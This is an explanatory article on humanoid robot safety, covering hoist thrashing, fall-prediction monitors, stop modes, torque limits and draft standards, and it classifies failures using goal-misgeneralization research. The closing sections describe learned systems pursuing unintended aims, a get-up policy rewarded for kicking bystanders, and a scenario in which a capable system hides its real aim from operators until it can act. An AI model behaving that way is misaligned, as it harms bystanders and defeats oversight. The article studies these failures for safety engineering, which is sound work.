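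A false alarm can make a walking humanoid fall, which the monitor is supposed to prevent, whereas on a factory arm it usually just wastes some production time. By the pendulum formula, a G1 walking at 1 metre a second has its capture point 27 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. A fallback that stops the feet where they are will tip the robot over, so the robot has to take at least one more step. Switching policies can also make the joint targets jump, because the new policy may target a different posture from the robot's current one.

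Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, measured how often a needless emergency stop would fail. Their G1 picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. The stop moves the robot into a standing pose with its arms raised beside its body. The researchers triggered it in simulation from states spread evenly through the task, and it failed in about 29 percent of them, usually because an arm hit something. Failures became more common when the simulated surfaces had more grip, because the stop brakes hard and the robot's forward momentum tips it over the edges of its feet if they cannot slip a little.

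They trained a monitor to predict which stops would fail, and its threshold sets how cautious it is:

| Threshold | Safe states correctly passed | Unsafe states correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% |

Sun and colleagues argue that flagging more than 99 percent of unsafe states would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety equipment. Their monitor reached that rate in simulation, at a setting that also flagged 38 percent of safe states. On recordings from the physical G1, it flagged 94.1 percent of unsafe states and 30 percent of safe ones. They consider this caution desirable because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. But at 50 checks a second, a 30 percent false-alarm rate would trigger a stop almost immediately. They leave connecting the monitor to an automatic stop for future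 work.

The load check at start-up largely avoids this problem. It runs once per start instead of 180,000 times an hour, and it runs before the robot has to balance, so after a false alarm the operator only has to lower the hoist and try again.

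## Stopping safely when balance needs power

When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to take over from the policy. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can stop safely by cutting power to its motors, because springs then clamp the brakes onto its joints and hold it in place. A standing humanoid would fall, because it stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said that if a humanoid loses power, "it can fall over and crush you." Some newer models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

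A stiff fall is also faster than it looks. If a uniform rod of length L tips over from upright, its top hits the ground at

speed = √(3 × g × L)

When a 1.8-metre rod, as tall as the H1, topples over, its top hits the floor at 7.3 metres a second, while an object dropped from that height lands at 5.9. If a robot folds at the knees and hips as it falls, its head hits the floor more gently.

The safe way to stop a robot depends on its position. Cutting the motors is nearly harmless when the robot hangs from a hoist, but makes a standing robot fall. The balance controller keeps a standing robot safe but can make a hanging one thrash.

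### Four ways to stop

According to Unitree's remote-control page for the G1, a person can swing the joints freely by hand in zero torque mode but feels clear resistance in damping mode. Damping mode keeps the derivative gain, which zero torque mode sets to zero along with the proportional gain. The robot can also hold a fixed posture, with both gains active and a constant target. Its sitting and squatting modes take up to five seconds to lower the body, and Unitree notes that neither includes balance control.

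| Stop | Standing | Hanging | Lying down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | legs buckle and the robot falls | limbs drop and swing until friction stops them | limbs go limp |
| Damping | robot falls, with the joints folding more slowly | limbs stop quickly | limbs settle slowly |
| Holding the default pose | may stay up on level ground, but cannot step | limbs move to the pose and stay there | motors pull the limbs towards a standing posture |
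| Controlled sit or fall | gentlest, if the controller works and there is room | no floor to land on | robot is already down |

In the one-joint model of a 47-kilogram robot, damping barely slows a fall from standing. With no torque, a lean doubles every 0.2 seconds. A damping gain of 5 slows that growth by only about 2 percent, because damping torque is proportional to speed and a body that has just begun to tip turns slowly. Holding the posture works better because the spring opposes about half of gravity's pull, but the lean still doubles every 0.3 seconds and the robot falls. The joint would need almost twice the stiffness to keep the robot up, and even then it could not take a step.

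The instructions for the two Unitree humanoids differ on what damping mode does. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual* says that pressing L2 and B together on the remote puts the H1 into damping mode and lowers it slowly to the ground. Unitree's quick-start guide for the G1 warns that the same buttons make the robot lose its balance and fall. Physics supports Unitree's warning, at least at ordinary gains. Each of the H1's legs carries about 230 newtons. If the knee is 10 centimetres in front of the line of that force, a damping gain of 5 lets the knee fold at 4.6 radians a second, or through a right angle in about a third of a second. A much higher gain would slow the folding, but a robot that hardly folds tips over more like the rod. Neither document gives the gain that the built-in mode uses.

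A controlled sit is the gentlest stop, but it depends on the program that may have just failed. It also needs a chair and, on the H1, a helper. MYBOTSHOP tells the operator to hold the robot by its rear bracket while it steps back and sits. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that when a knee stops responding, for example, the company's 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance, and collapses onto itself if it can't.

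Once a robot is on the floor, damping does little harm unless it interrupts a get-up attempt halfway, in which case the trunk drops. Commanding a standing pose is riskier. If a hip is 1 radian from its default angle and the stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian, the hip starts moving back with 200 newton-metres of torque.

### Damping on a hoist

A robot on a hoist can go into damping mode with almost no risk, because the rope carries its weight. In the one-joint model, a damping gain of 5 slows a shank thrashing at 20 radians a second to about 1 radian a second within 0.18 seconds. A whole leg has five times the inertia, so it takes about 0.9 seconds.

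That makes the length of the thrashing at REK surprising. The H1 kept thrashing until the crane came down, and the press accounts don't mention anyone trying to stop it. The operator may have been too slow, since a free shank in the model completes four full swings in the second it takes to recognise the problem and press two buttons. Perhaps nobody was holding the remote. Or the stop may have failed to override the running program. Unitree says the damping buttons remain effective on the G1 even in debug mode, where customers run their own programs. For the H1, MYBOTSHOP lists the same buttons in debug mode as a way to end a diagnostic pose, but doesn't explain what happens if another program is still sending joint targets.

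A program could also switch to damping automatically as soon as the feet carry no weight and any joint exceeds 5 radians a second, without waiting until the feet have been unloaded for 0.3 seconds. In the one-joint model, damping would stop the unstable limb roughly a fifth of a second after it passed that speed, so the robot would twitch but not thrash long enough to shake a crane.

### What the instructions ask of the operator

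The manufacturers avoid the problem by having the operator lower the robot's feet to the ground before the balance controller starts. Unitree's quick-start guide for the G1 also covers what to do while the robot is in the air. The operator switches it on, waits about a minute until the ankles click against their limits, then waits another 30 seconds. The operator next puts the robot into damping mode and then into a ready posture, in which the motors hold the legs at fixed angles. Neither damping nor holding a posture depends on the floor.

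People who run their own policies follow a similar order. Open-source programs for the G1 begin with zero torque, move the joints to the default pose when the operator presses a button, and wait while the operator lowers the hoist. Another button press starts the policy. The public code for FALCON, the controller trained with forces on its hands, comes with a caution to make sure the robot's feet touch the ground before its policies run, and advice to test in a second simulator first and begin with low PD gains. The example program in FFTAI's documentation for Fourier's GR2 humanoid prompts the operator to press a key once the robot is standing firmly, and waits for the key without measuring the load on the feet.

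Anyone who loads a policy onto an H1 this way needs a hoist. The robot's built-in motion program starts automatically at power-on and keeps sending zero-speed commands, even when nobody touches the remote. If a customer's program sends joint commands at the same time, the two conflict, and MYBOTSHOP warns that the robot may jitter. To prevent this, the operator must first put the robot into develop mode, and under the manual's rules the robot must be suspended and damped at the time. The operator then has to lower it before starting the policy. The conflict is also another possible cause of shaking on a hoist, unrelated to training.

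The normal shutdown carries the same risk. For both robots, the operator reattaches the rope to the standing robot, raises the hook until the rope pulls, and then presses the damping buttons. The balance controller therefore runs briefly against a taut rope, which Dong and colleagues found readily makes a robot unstable. This lasts longer if the operator raises the hook a little too far or pauses before pressing the buttons.

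Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021), for a four-legged robot, tells users not to lift it after switching to sport mode, because it may then "perform unpredictable actions" that damage the robot or hurt people. The manual doesn't explain why lifting has this effect, and the Go1's controller may not have been a neural network. If it wasn't, lifting can also disturb hand-designed balance controllers.

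All of these rules rely on the operator, and the button combinations are easy to confuse. Unitree's guide starts the G1's controller with R2 and A, while an earlier manual for the same robot gives R2 and X. The guide gives L1 and A for damping in the seated start, and L2 and B in the hanging one. L2 and A move the robot into or out of a squat in normal operation, but put it into a diagnostic pose in debug mode. The remote-control page links to separate button guides for different software versions. In an emergency, someone who learned on an older version could press a combination that does something they don't intend.

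MYBOTSHOP also requires an operator to support the H1 during both hoisted and seated starts, by the rope of the protective frame or by the rear bracket. This protects the robot from tipping, but it puts a person within reach of the limbs just as the balance controller takes over.

According to Unitree's documentation, the G1's light strip is blue in normal operation, orange in damping mode, purple in zero-torque mode, yellow in debug mode and red when there is an error. If the strip is visible in a video of a thrashing G1, and the robot's software version uses these colours, a viewer could tell whether the robot was in debug mode. That would narrow down the cause of a kick like the one in February 2026, but it would not identify the policy.

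### Limits on torque, speed and sudden commands

Engineers can also limit what a policy can command. These limits work in every position and don't depend on anyone recognising that the robot is in trouble, but they can make it harder for the robot to save itself from a fall. The figures below come from the simplified models used earlier.

**Torque.** A torque cap low enough to make a hanging robot harmless would stop a walking robot from catching itself. If a 47-kilogram robot's toes reach 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, its ankles can use at most 46 newton-metres between them, because anything more tips the feet. Capping each joint at 46 newton-metres would therefore not restrict the ankles, but it would do little against thrashing, because that torque can still accelerate a free shank at about 150 radians per second squared. The cap would also weaken the knees. When the robot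 catches itself on one leg, that leg carries at least 460 newtons, and a knee limited to 46 newton-metres gives way once it is more than 10 centimetres in front of the line of force.

A foot-speed limit of 5 metres a second would still allow the step needed after the hard push in the earlier capture-point example. That step needs an average speed of about 2.4 metres a second, and a foot that speeds up and slows down evenly peaks at about twice its average speed. In the pendulum model, a foot with a lower average speed would never reach the capture point, because the point moves away faster and faster. The limit would cut the thrashing foot's speed from 8 metres a second to 5 and its kinetic energy by about 60 percent, but being hit by it would still hurt.

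A speed limit works better on the arms. Swinging them does little for a G1's balance, so slowing them removes one of the main dangers to a bystander with little added risk of a fall.

A program can limit how far a joint target moves between updates. The oscillation that swings the free shank at 20 radians a second moves the target by up to 0.26 radian per update. With a limit of 0.1 radian per update, the target can move only about 0.3 radian each way before reversing, and the shank reaches about half its former speed. The limit also delays strong corrections. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, adding 150 newton-metres requires moving the target by 0.75 radian. That takes eight updates, or 0.16 seconds, during which a lean grows by about 75%.

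A limit in the deployed program applies in every state, unlike the training penalties on torque and jerky commands. Engineers could make it strict while the feet carry no weight and loosen it once they do. Many users have to set such values themselves. The *Guide for Sim2Real Training & Deployment* (2025), published with the FastTD3 training code, warns that running learned policies on hardware can be very dangerous and leaves readers to set the damping, stiffness and torque limits correctly.

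### Learning to fall

When a robot cannot stay up, a controller can still influence how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for the G1 that monitors an ordinary walking policy, predicts when a fall is unavoidable, and hands control to a policy trained to land with little damage.

To obtain falls for training, they disturbed a simulated walking robot in six ways that they had seen cause falls on hardware:

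- sensor noise 2 to 10 times stronger than in the walking policy's training
- sudden changes of up to 2 metres a second in the trunk's speed
- a slipping foot
- obstacles up to 15 centimetres high
- delays of up to 200 milliseconds
- joint gains between a fifth and three times their normal values, with the centre of mass shifted by 10 centimetres

The researchers collected 81,920 runs, each combining one to three of these. The list covers many of the ways a walking robot can fail, but none of the runs removed the floor.

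The predictor is a small network with a memory, a single layer of 64 units that takes less than half a millisecond per check. Its inputs are tilt, rotation rate, joint angles and joint speeds. A stumble turns into a fall gradually, so the designers had to decide which moments to label as falling. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run up to the impact as safe and a short window just before the impact as falling. They left the uncertain stretch in between out of training, which improved the predictor considerably. With a falling window of 0.2 seconds, it had a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent and gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before impact. With a window of 0.4 seconds, the warning grew to 0.70 seconds and the false-alarm rate to 0.16 percent. The paper's text reports the 0.41-second warning for a 0.1-second window, but its table lists 0.29 seconds and a false-alarm rate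 of 0.04 percent for that window.

At 50 checks a second, 0.06 percent comes to 108 false alarms an hour. The rate for ordinary walking is probably lower, because the tests included many disturbed runs, and the researchers had no false alarms when they pushed a physical G1 gently. But each false alarm makes a robot fall when it could have stayed up. The researchers also had to retrain the predictor for a walking policy with a different gait, although the falling policy transferred without changes.

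The falling policy practised in runs of 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, so that the reward for a gentle landing came soon after the actions that produced it. It began from random poses just above the ground and later from states that the predictor had flagged. Most of the reward came from avoiding damage, in three parts:

- **Contact force.** The program penalises force on each part of the body beyond that part's own weight. It multiplies the force by 1,000 for the head and hands, by 1 for the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. It then adds the average over all the parts touching something to 0.3 times the largest value.
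- **Joint force.** It penalises forces that strain the structure of a joint, relative to a threshold based on the hardware's specifications.
- **Joint torque.** It penalises outside loads that twist a joint beyond its motor's rated torque.

Smaller penalties discourage high joint speeds, accelerations and abrupt changes in output. Training took 280 hours on graphics cards.

In simulation, the researchers compared four responses across more than 5,000 falls that began at up to 4 metres a second:

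| Response to a fall | Peak contact force (N) | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Contacts with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy keeps running | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Default pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues' headline result is that SafeFall reduces peak contact force by 68.3 percent and peak joint torque by 78.4 percent, compared with a walking policy that keeps running until the robot hits the floor. Compared with damping, which an operator can already select, the reductions are 59 and 57 percent. Contact force under the walking policy also varied widely between falls, with a standard deviation of 2,542 newtons.

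The torque figures measure how hard the landing twists the joints, not how hard the motors drive the limbs. With the walking policy, the worst-loaded joint averaged more than 12 times its designed torque, far more than its motor could produce. So the 78.4 percent reduction doesn't show that SafeFall thrashes less, although its penalties on speed and jerky output probably reduce thrashing.

On a physical G1, the largest impulse from the ground over 100 milliseconds during a fall was 286 newton-seconds with SafeFall, 22 percent below the 367 with damping. The tests covered pushes from several directions, a misstep off a 30-centimetre platform and a trip while running at 3 metres a second. The researchers consider SafeFall reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground.

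In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained another falling policy for the G1 and compared it with zero torque, which Meng and colleagues had not tested. Their simulated robots fell after pushes of 350 to 750 newtons to the head, torso or pelvis, or after a leg motor failed. Zero torque was worst on all three measures: contact force, the kinetic energy of the body parts, and the speed at which joints hit their mechanical stops. The ordinary walking policy did worse than holding the default pose on contact force and joint speed at the stops. Both teams found in simulation that leaving a walking policy running during a fall does more damage than holding a pose.

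The paper's own falling policy had the lowest contact force and kinetic energy. It spread the legs and braced the upper body with bent arms that formed a triangle with the ground. An earlier attempt rewarded bracing directly, and the robot pushed its arms out straight, which would probably have broken the joints. In the test on a physical G1, a researcher pushed the robot while the team switched it to the falling policy, so the trial did not test fall detection.

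Both policies protect the robot. Neither paper describes a simulated person, and the rewards in SafeFall may even make falls more dangerous for people nearby. A blow to the hand is penalized 2,000 times as heavily as the same blow to the elbow, which encourages the policy to land on its elbows, as Meng and colleagues observed. In some falls it also turned the waist by 180 degrees. Shi and colleagues found that their policy moved a larger share of the robot's kinetic energy into the shoulders and elbows and away from the head and trunk. That does not make the fall safer for someone standing beside the robot, who could be hit by an elbow carrying more energy. A robot that falls over a smaller area might be safer for that person, even if it suffers more damage.

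Padding could help protect the people and objects a robot falls on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre, a 6-millimetre layer lowered the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops from that height and cracked the concrete below, while padded joints survived more than 40 without visibly damaging the floor. The team includes employees of the robot maker ENGINEAI. These tests measured damage to robots and floors, not injuries to people.

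### Emergency stops and lost remote links

An emergency stop button does different things on different robots:

| Robot | Emergency stop | Effect given by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | two buttons on the remote | damping; the robot loses its balance and falls |
| Unitree H1 | the same two buttons | damping; the robot lowers itself slowly, according to MYBOTSHOP |
| AgiBot X2 | a command on the remote | zero torque |
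| Rainbow Robotics RBQ (four legs) | a button on the robot's rear | strong damping; the robot may settle to the floor |

AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* recommends damping before zero torque as the safer way to shut down normally, but tells users to go directly to zero torque in an emergency. If Shi and colleagues' simulations carry over to the X2, a standing robot would fall harder that way than with damping first. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warns against using the emergency stop button for everyday stops, because the robot loses its controlled stability. A person also has to get within reach of a misbehaving robot to press the button.

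A stop button on a wireless remote works only while the radio link is up. On robots that don't have to balance, engineers can treat a lost link as an emergency. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to a wheeled research robot at the University of Hertfordshire, lists a disconnected wireless stop among the events that halt the robot automatically. A humanoid that cut its motors at every radio dropout would fall each time, which is a reason to let it keep balancing when the link drops.

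A robot may also need stopping after its link has failed. If the remote for Unitree's four-legged Go1 fails, the operator can no longer make the robot lie down, so Unitree tells them to hold it by a strap, to keep it from slamming into the ground, and switch it off at the battery. This is much harder on a thrashing humanoid. The H1 has two batteries under its left arm, and MYBOTSHOP tells users to press both buttons at once, then press again and hold them for three seconds. The G1 needs a press followed by a hold of more than two seconds, and the X2 needs about five. If the remote really did fail in Beijing, the staff may have had to do something like this while the robot was kicking.

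A robot's response to a lost link could depend on its posture. If it is standing, it could stop walking and keep its balance. If its gravity reading shows that it has been lying down for a second or two, it could switch to damping, since it can't fall any further. This check needs only the tilt sensor that every policy already uses, and at worst it would normally interrupt an attempt to get up.

### Standards for robots that balance

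ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing safety requirements for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The document, ISO 25785-1, covers legged and wheeled balancing robots. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, with several rounds of comments and voting still to come. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. Mint reports that the panel expects to publish by mid-2028. A European version is also under way. The German standards body DIN lists the project on its website as *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, with a start date of January 2026.

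The draft's scope includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Starting a walking policy while the robot is off the ground might qualify, particularly for a company that warned customers in 2021 not to lift a running robot. The public summary doesn't mention hoists or learned controllers. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which could leave out a humanoid steered by joystick, even if a policy keeps it upright. It also covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a public performance or a stand at a robot show.

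A separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, may cover some of those uses. Its second edition, now in the final approval phase, applies to personal and commercial robots. According to The Robot Report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE has called for ways to measure stability, test methods, and standards for how balancing robots should behave when they fall. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, and took public comments on the draft until 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

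## What kind of failure this is

Whether an engineer should respond to thrashing with more training, a different reward or a stricter start-up routine depends on what went wrong. In its entry for the May 2025 clip, the OECD says that the robot "attacked" an engineer, which suggests that the robot had a purpose. Researchers who study learned systems distinguish a system that uses its skills for an aim nobody wanted from one that has lost its skills.

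### Wrong aims and lost skills

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the difference with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the character still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim its designers did not want. Training did not favour running to the coin over running to the end, because both had always earned the same reward.

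A system that loses its competence in a new situation has a capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated 3D world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert. When the agent's view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When the agent had its normal view but the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner past every obstacle and kept losing points, because it had misgeneralized its goal.

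Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to calculate which failure has occurred. It compares two explanations of the path a system took:

p(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over many policies that each seek a different goal, and p_device is its probability averaged over policies that seek no goal. Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation in a small maze. One policy went to the goal's training location after the goal had moved, and it scored 0.9999. Another got stuck when they moved its starting point, and it scored 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so an engineer working on a humanoid has to argue what kind of failure occurred without it.

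For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning it needs little extra tuning to do the task well compared with learning it from scratch, and that its behaviour accomplish some other aim. If the system isn't capable of the intended task, they class the failure as a capability failure.

### The hanging robot

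Thrashing on a hoist looks like a capability failure because the policy could balance and walk on the floor, but its movements in the air achieve nothing that training rewarded.

Nobody has established whether REK's policy had ever worked on the ground. The evidence is better for the controllers that Dong and colleagues tested. In simulated walking with the smallest forces on the hands, HAFO's average error in following speed commands was 0.33 metres a second, compared with 0.36 for the version trained without outside forces. Both errors were large for commands that never exceeded 0.5 metres a second, but the two controllers walked about equally well. On the rope, only the version trained without outside forces thrashed.

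Showing that the movements achieve nothing is harder. If the policy treats the rope's swing as a fall, as Dong and colleagues believe, its commands may be what a standing robot would need. Likewise, the agent with the flipped view may have steered correctly for the picture it received. Shah and colleagues still call that a capability failure, because they judge behaviour by what it accomplishes in the new situation. On a hoist, leg movements don't reduce the lean, and they make the trunk rotate faster.

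Thrashing is also a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' account, in which capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and goals to understanding the reward. Lifting the robot changes how its body responds to its actions.

The reward doesn't seem to be at fault, because an ordinary walking reward already favours hanging still over thrashing, but the training program never applied it to a hanging robot. A hanging robot that was told to stand and kept still would score well on most terms, because its speed would match the command, its trunk would be upright and its torques would be small. Thrashing would score badly. If the output change of 4.52 in Dong and colleagues' suspension tests is the combined change across all joints, and each output is scaled by 0.25, the joint targets move by a combined 1.13 radians per step. Under the weights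 in *Booster Gym*, the penalty for that is about 1.3, more than the full reward for perfect forward speed.

Goal misgeneralization on a hoist would probably look much calmer than thrashing. A policy with a gait clock might step smoothly in time with the clock, even though stepping in the air serves no purpose, because stepping that way had always earned reward on the floor.

One part of Shah and colleagues' test remains open, which is whether an ordinary walking policy is capable of hanging still. An engineer could continue training the policy with HAFO's virtual rope and measure how much practice it needs before it hangs quietly, compared with an untrained network. If it needed very little, it would count as capable under their definition. The thrashing would then fit neither category neatly, because the policy would have the capability but would not be pursuing any other recognisable aim.

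### The robot that kicks while getting up

Two fallen robots can kick in the same way for different reasons, so the classification depends on which program is running:

| Program running on the floor | Score on its own reward | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | low | capability failure |
| Learned get-up policy | high, if the robot stands up | the reward leaves out bystanders |
| Hand-written sequence of poses | it has no reward | the design leaves out bystanders |

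Under Langosco and colleagues' definitions, a learned get-up policy that kicks someone and then stands up is a case of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization, even though it is competent at an unwanted aim. They reserve goal misgeneralization for systems that score poorly on their training reward because they are pursuing something else, and they blame the reward when a system behaves badly but still scores well. The published get-up rewards leave out bystanders, so a kick that helps the robot up earns a high score. Eren Chen's description of a robot trained to do "whatever it takes" to stand also fits reward misspecification, if a learned policy was running at all.

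A get-up policy with cameras could misgeneralize its goal. Suppose its designers penalised collisions with obstacles but always placed obstacles to the robot's left during training. The policy might learn to keep its left side clear and then kick a person on its right.

More training could fix a capability failure but make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument about systems that plan with a learned model of the world. Improving a model that predicts the effects of actions badly should reduce capability failures, but if the system's estimate of reward is also systematically biased, a better model helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A get-up policy doesn't usually plan with such a model, but a similar risk applies. A robot that has learned to push itself up from more positions and on more surfaces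 will do so in more places where someone might be crouching.

### Blaming the operator

Liv called the accident at REK human error, and by his account it was. But a designer still has to decide which human errors a machine should withstand. The case for withstanding an error is strong if people are likely to make it, the machine can detect it easily, and the consequences are serious.

People are likely to start a policy while the robot is in the air. Dong and colleagues describe the usual start-up, with the feet on the ground first, as relatively cumbersome, and some instructions teach a different order. NVIDIA's *Quick Start* for SONIC, a whole-body controller for the G1, strongly recommends learning the controls in a simulator before running the real robot. There, the user starts the policy and then presses a key to drop the robot to the ground. Someone who followed the same order with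 a real robot on a hoist would start the policy before lowering the robot.

Running a policy on a gantry can also be intentional. UniLab's *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware* begins its closed-loop tests by running the policy while a gantry holds the robot, and specifies a special motor torque setting for that stage.

The error is also easy to detect, since a program can estimate the load on the feet before it starts the policy. *sonic agibot x2 port*, a write-up of adapting SONIC to AgiBot's X2, describes a script that blocks the start until joint positions, speeds and efforts, along with the tilt readings, are within set limits. Adding a lower limit on knee effort would keep such a script from starting the policy on a hanging robot.

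The same team fixed another problem that people might have blamed on the operator. When control passed between the X2's own software and the team's, both programs sent joint commands for about 1.6 seconds, and the motors whirred audibly. The operator could not have shortened this overlap by being more careful, but a stricter handover procedure cut it to 0.20 seconds.

UniLab also advises engineers to reject invalid outputs, keep every joint target within the joint's range, and test the watchdog, pose monitor and stop thresholds independently of the policy. Independent tests matter because a stop tested only with the manufacturer's controller may fail when a customer loads a different one.

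A manufacturer cannot protect customers who bypass its software, and a robot that refused every unfamiliar program would be useless for research. When customers bypass the software, whoever wrote the program that starts the policy is responsible instead. If the REK team wrote or downloaded a start program without a load check, Liv's admission of human error may apply to the program's author as well as the person who pressed the button.

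Human error explains why the policy was running in the air, but not why it responded violently. HAFO started its robot in the air on purpose, and the robot's limbs stayed fairly still.

### Controllers that people wrote by hand

A critic could also object that none of this is special to learning. Hand-written controllers fail in similar ways, and a common example is integrator windup. Many controllers add a third term to the PD formula, which grows with the accumulated error:

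added torque = integral gain × sum of the error over time

The integral term sums the error over time to remove small errors that the spring term leaves behind. When the motor cannot correct the error, the sum keeps growing. Suppose a balance controller has an integral gain of 50 newton-metres per radian-second and the robot leans 0.1 radian against a taut rope for 10 seconds. The integral term grows to 50 newton-metres. If the operator then slackens the rope, the motors still apply that torque, although the robot may no longer need it. Engineers usually prevent this by capping the sum or freezing it while the motor is at its limit.

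A hand-written walking controller can also assume that the feet are on the floor. It typically sets how hard each foot should push and computes the joint torques needed. For a standing G1 with bent knees, that is about 17 newton-metres at each knee. If a foot is in the air but the controller still treats it as being on the floor, the same torque acts on a shank that is free to swing. In the one-joint model, the shank reaches nearly 6 radians a second in a tenth of a second, and the foot moves at more than 2 metres a second.

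No published log appears to show a hoisted humanoid thrashing for either of these reasons. The closest robotics example is Unitree's 2021 warning against lifting a running Go1, whose controller may not have been a neural network. A much better documented case is the loss of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They crashed after a hand-written flight-control program, acting on a faulty reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Like the policy on a hanging robot, the program applied strong corrections for a situation that didn't exist. But the aircraft's sensor was wrong, whereas a hanging robot's sensors can be accurate while the policy responds badly to what they measure.

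So the critic is right that this kind of failure doesn't require learning. Learning mainly makes the cause harder for an engineer to find and repair. In a hand-written controller, the assumption of foot contact is usually a variable or an equation, which the engineer can find, test and switch off when the feet carry no load. In a trained policy, the same assumption exists only in the combined effect of some 220,000 weights, so the engineer has to discover it by testing the robot, or guess it from the training program, and then retrain the policy.

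Hand-written controllers also have weaknesses in unfamiliar conditions. Dong and colleagues argue that model-based methods are poorly suited to unknown or rapidly changing conditions because they depend on precise models of forces planned in advance. Replacing a learned policy with a hand-written one would make the assumptions easier to read, but it wouldn't guarantee that they hold on a rope.

### Why a controller that has lost its skill can still do harm

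Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a system with the wrong aim can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure only risks "accidents due to incompetence". Shah and colleagues compare the two failures by score. In their world of coloured spheres, an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1, while one that follows the misleading partner loses a lot of points.

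A random move does little harm in that world, but on a humanoid every output goes to motors. No part of the standard control loop reduces the torque when the policy reaches a state it can't handle. Even an output of zero commands the default pose at full stiffness rather than zero torque. A system that loses competence can therefore still command as much force as before.

Not every incompetent controller is violent, since some fallen G1s don't thrash. The harm from thrashing is also more limited than the harm from goal misgeneralization, because a thrashing robot doesn't pursue anyone. A person who steps out of its reach is mostly safe, unless the robot brings down its crane. Langosco and colleagues may well be right that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous in very capable systems, but an accident due to incompetence in today's humanoids can already break someone's nose.

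The point also applies to other learned systems that control machinery directly, such as robot arms and four-legged robots. Shah and colleagues offer a broader way to look for such cases. They warn that a system's behaviour may depend on features that never changed during training, and give the example of an assistant that books restaurant dinners because it was trained before a pandemic. For an ordinary walking policy, the floor is one of these fixed features. Shah and colleagues list domain randomization among the remedies, citing a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, and say that the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

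The point applies less well when another competent program stands between the learned system and the motors. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) connected their whole-body controller to a larger model that chooses movements from camera images and instructions. In one version, the larger model described body poses explicitly, and the robot moved jerkily and steered badly. In another, it chose from a compact set of motion codes that the controller had learned to turn into whole-body movements. The average success rate over three tasks was 27 percent with explicit poses and 68 percent with the codes, and the researchers describe the movements as smoother and safer with the codes. The controller reduced the effect of the larger model's mistakes. When the controller itself fails on a hoist, only the PD loop and the torque limits stand between it and the motors.

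It carries over least to systems whose output is text for a person to read. Shah and colleagues describe a language model that had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" This case of goal misgeneralization is harmless because the reader can ignore the question, just as they could ignore a nonsensical reply caused by a capability failure. If software runs the text as commands, however, the reader has no chance to ignore a bad output before it takes effect.

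Thrashing is also not evidence for the most serious scenarios that Shah and colleagues discuss, in which a highly capable system hides its real aim from its operators until it is safe to act. Those scenarios require coherent behaviour over a long time, which the REK robot's limb movements don't show.

### Would far more training data solve it?

If the cause is a loss of competence, a controller that is competent in many more situations should thrash less. The strongest evidence for broadening competence comes from Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained a controller called SONIC to reproduce 611 hours of motion-captured human movement, or more than 100 million frames. The largest network had 42 million weights, 35 times as many as the smallest, and the largest training run used 128 graphics processors for a week.

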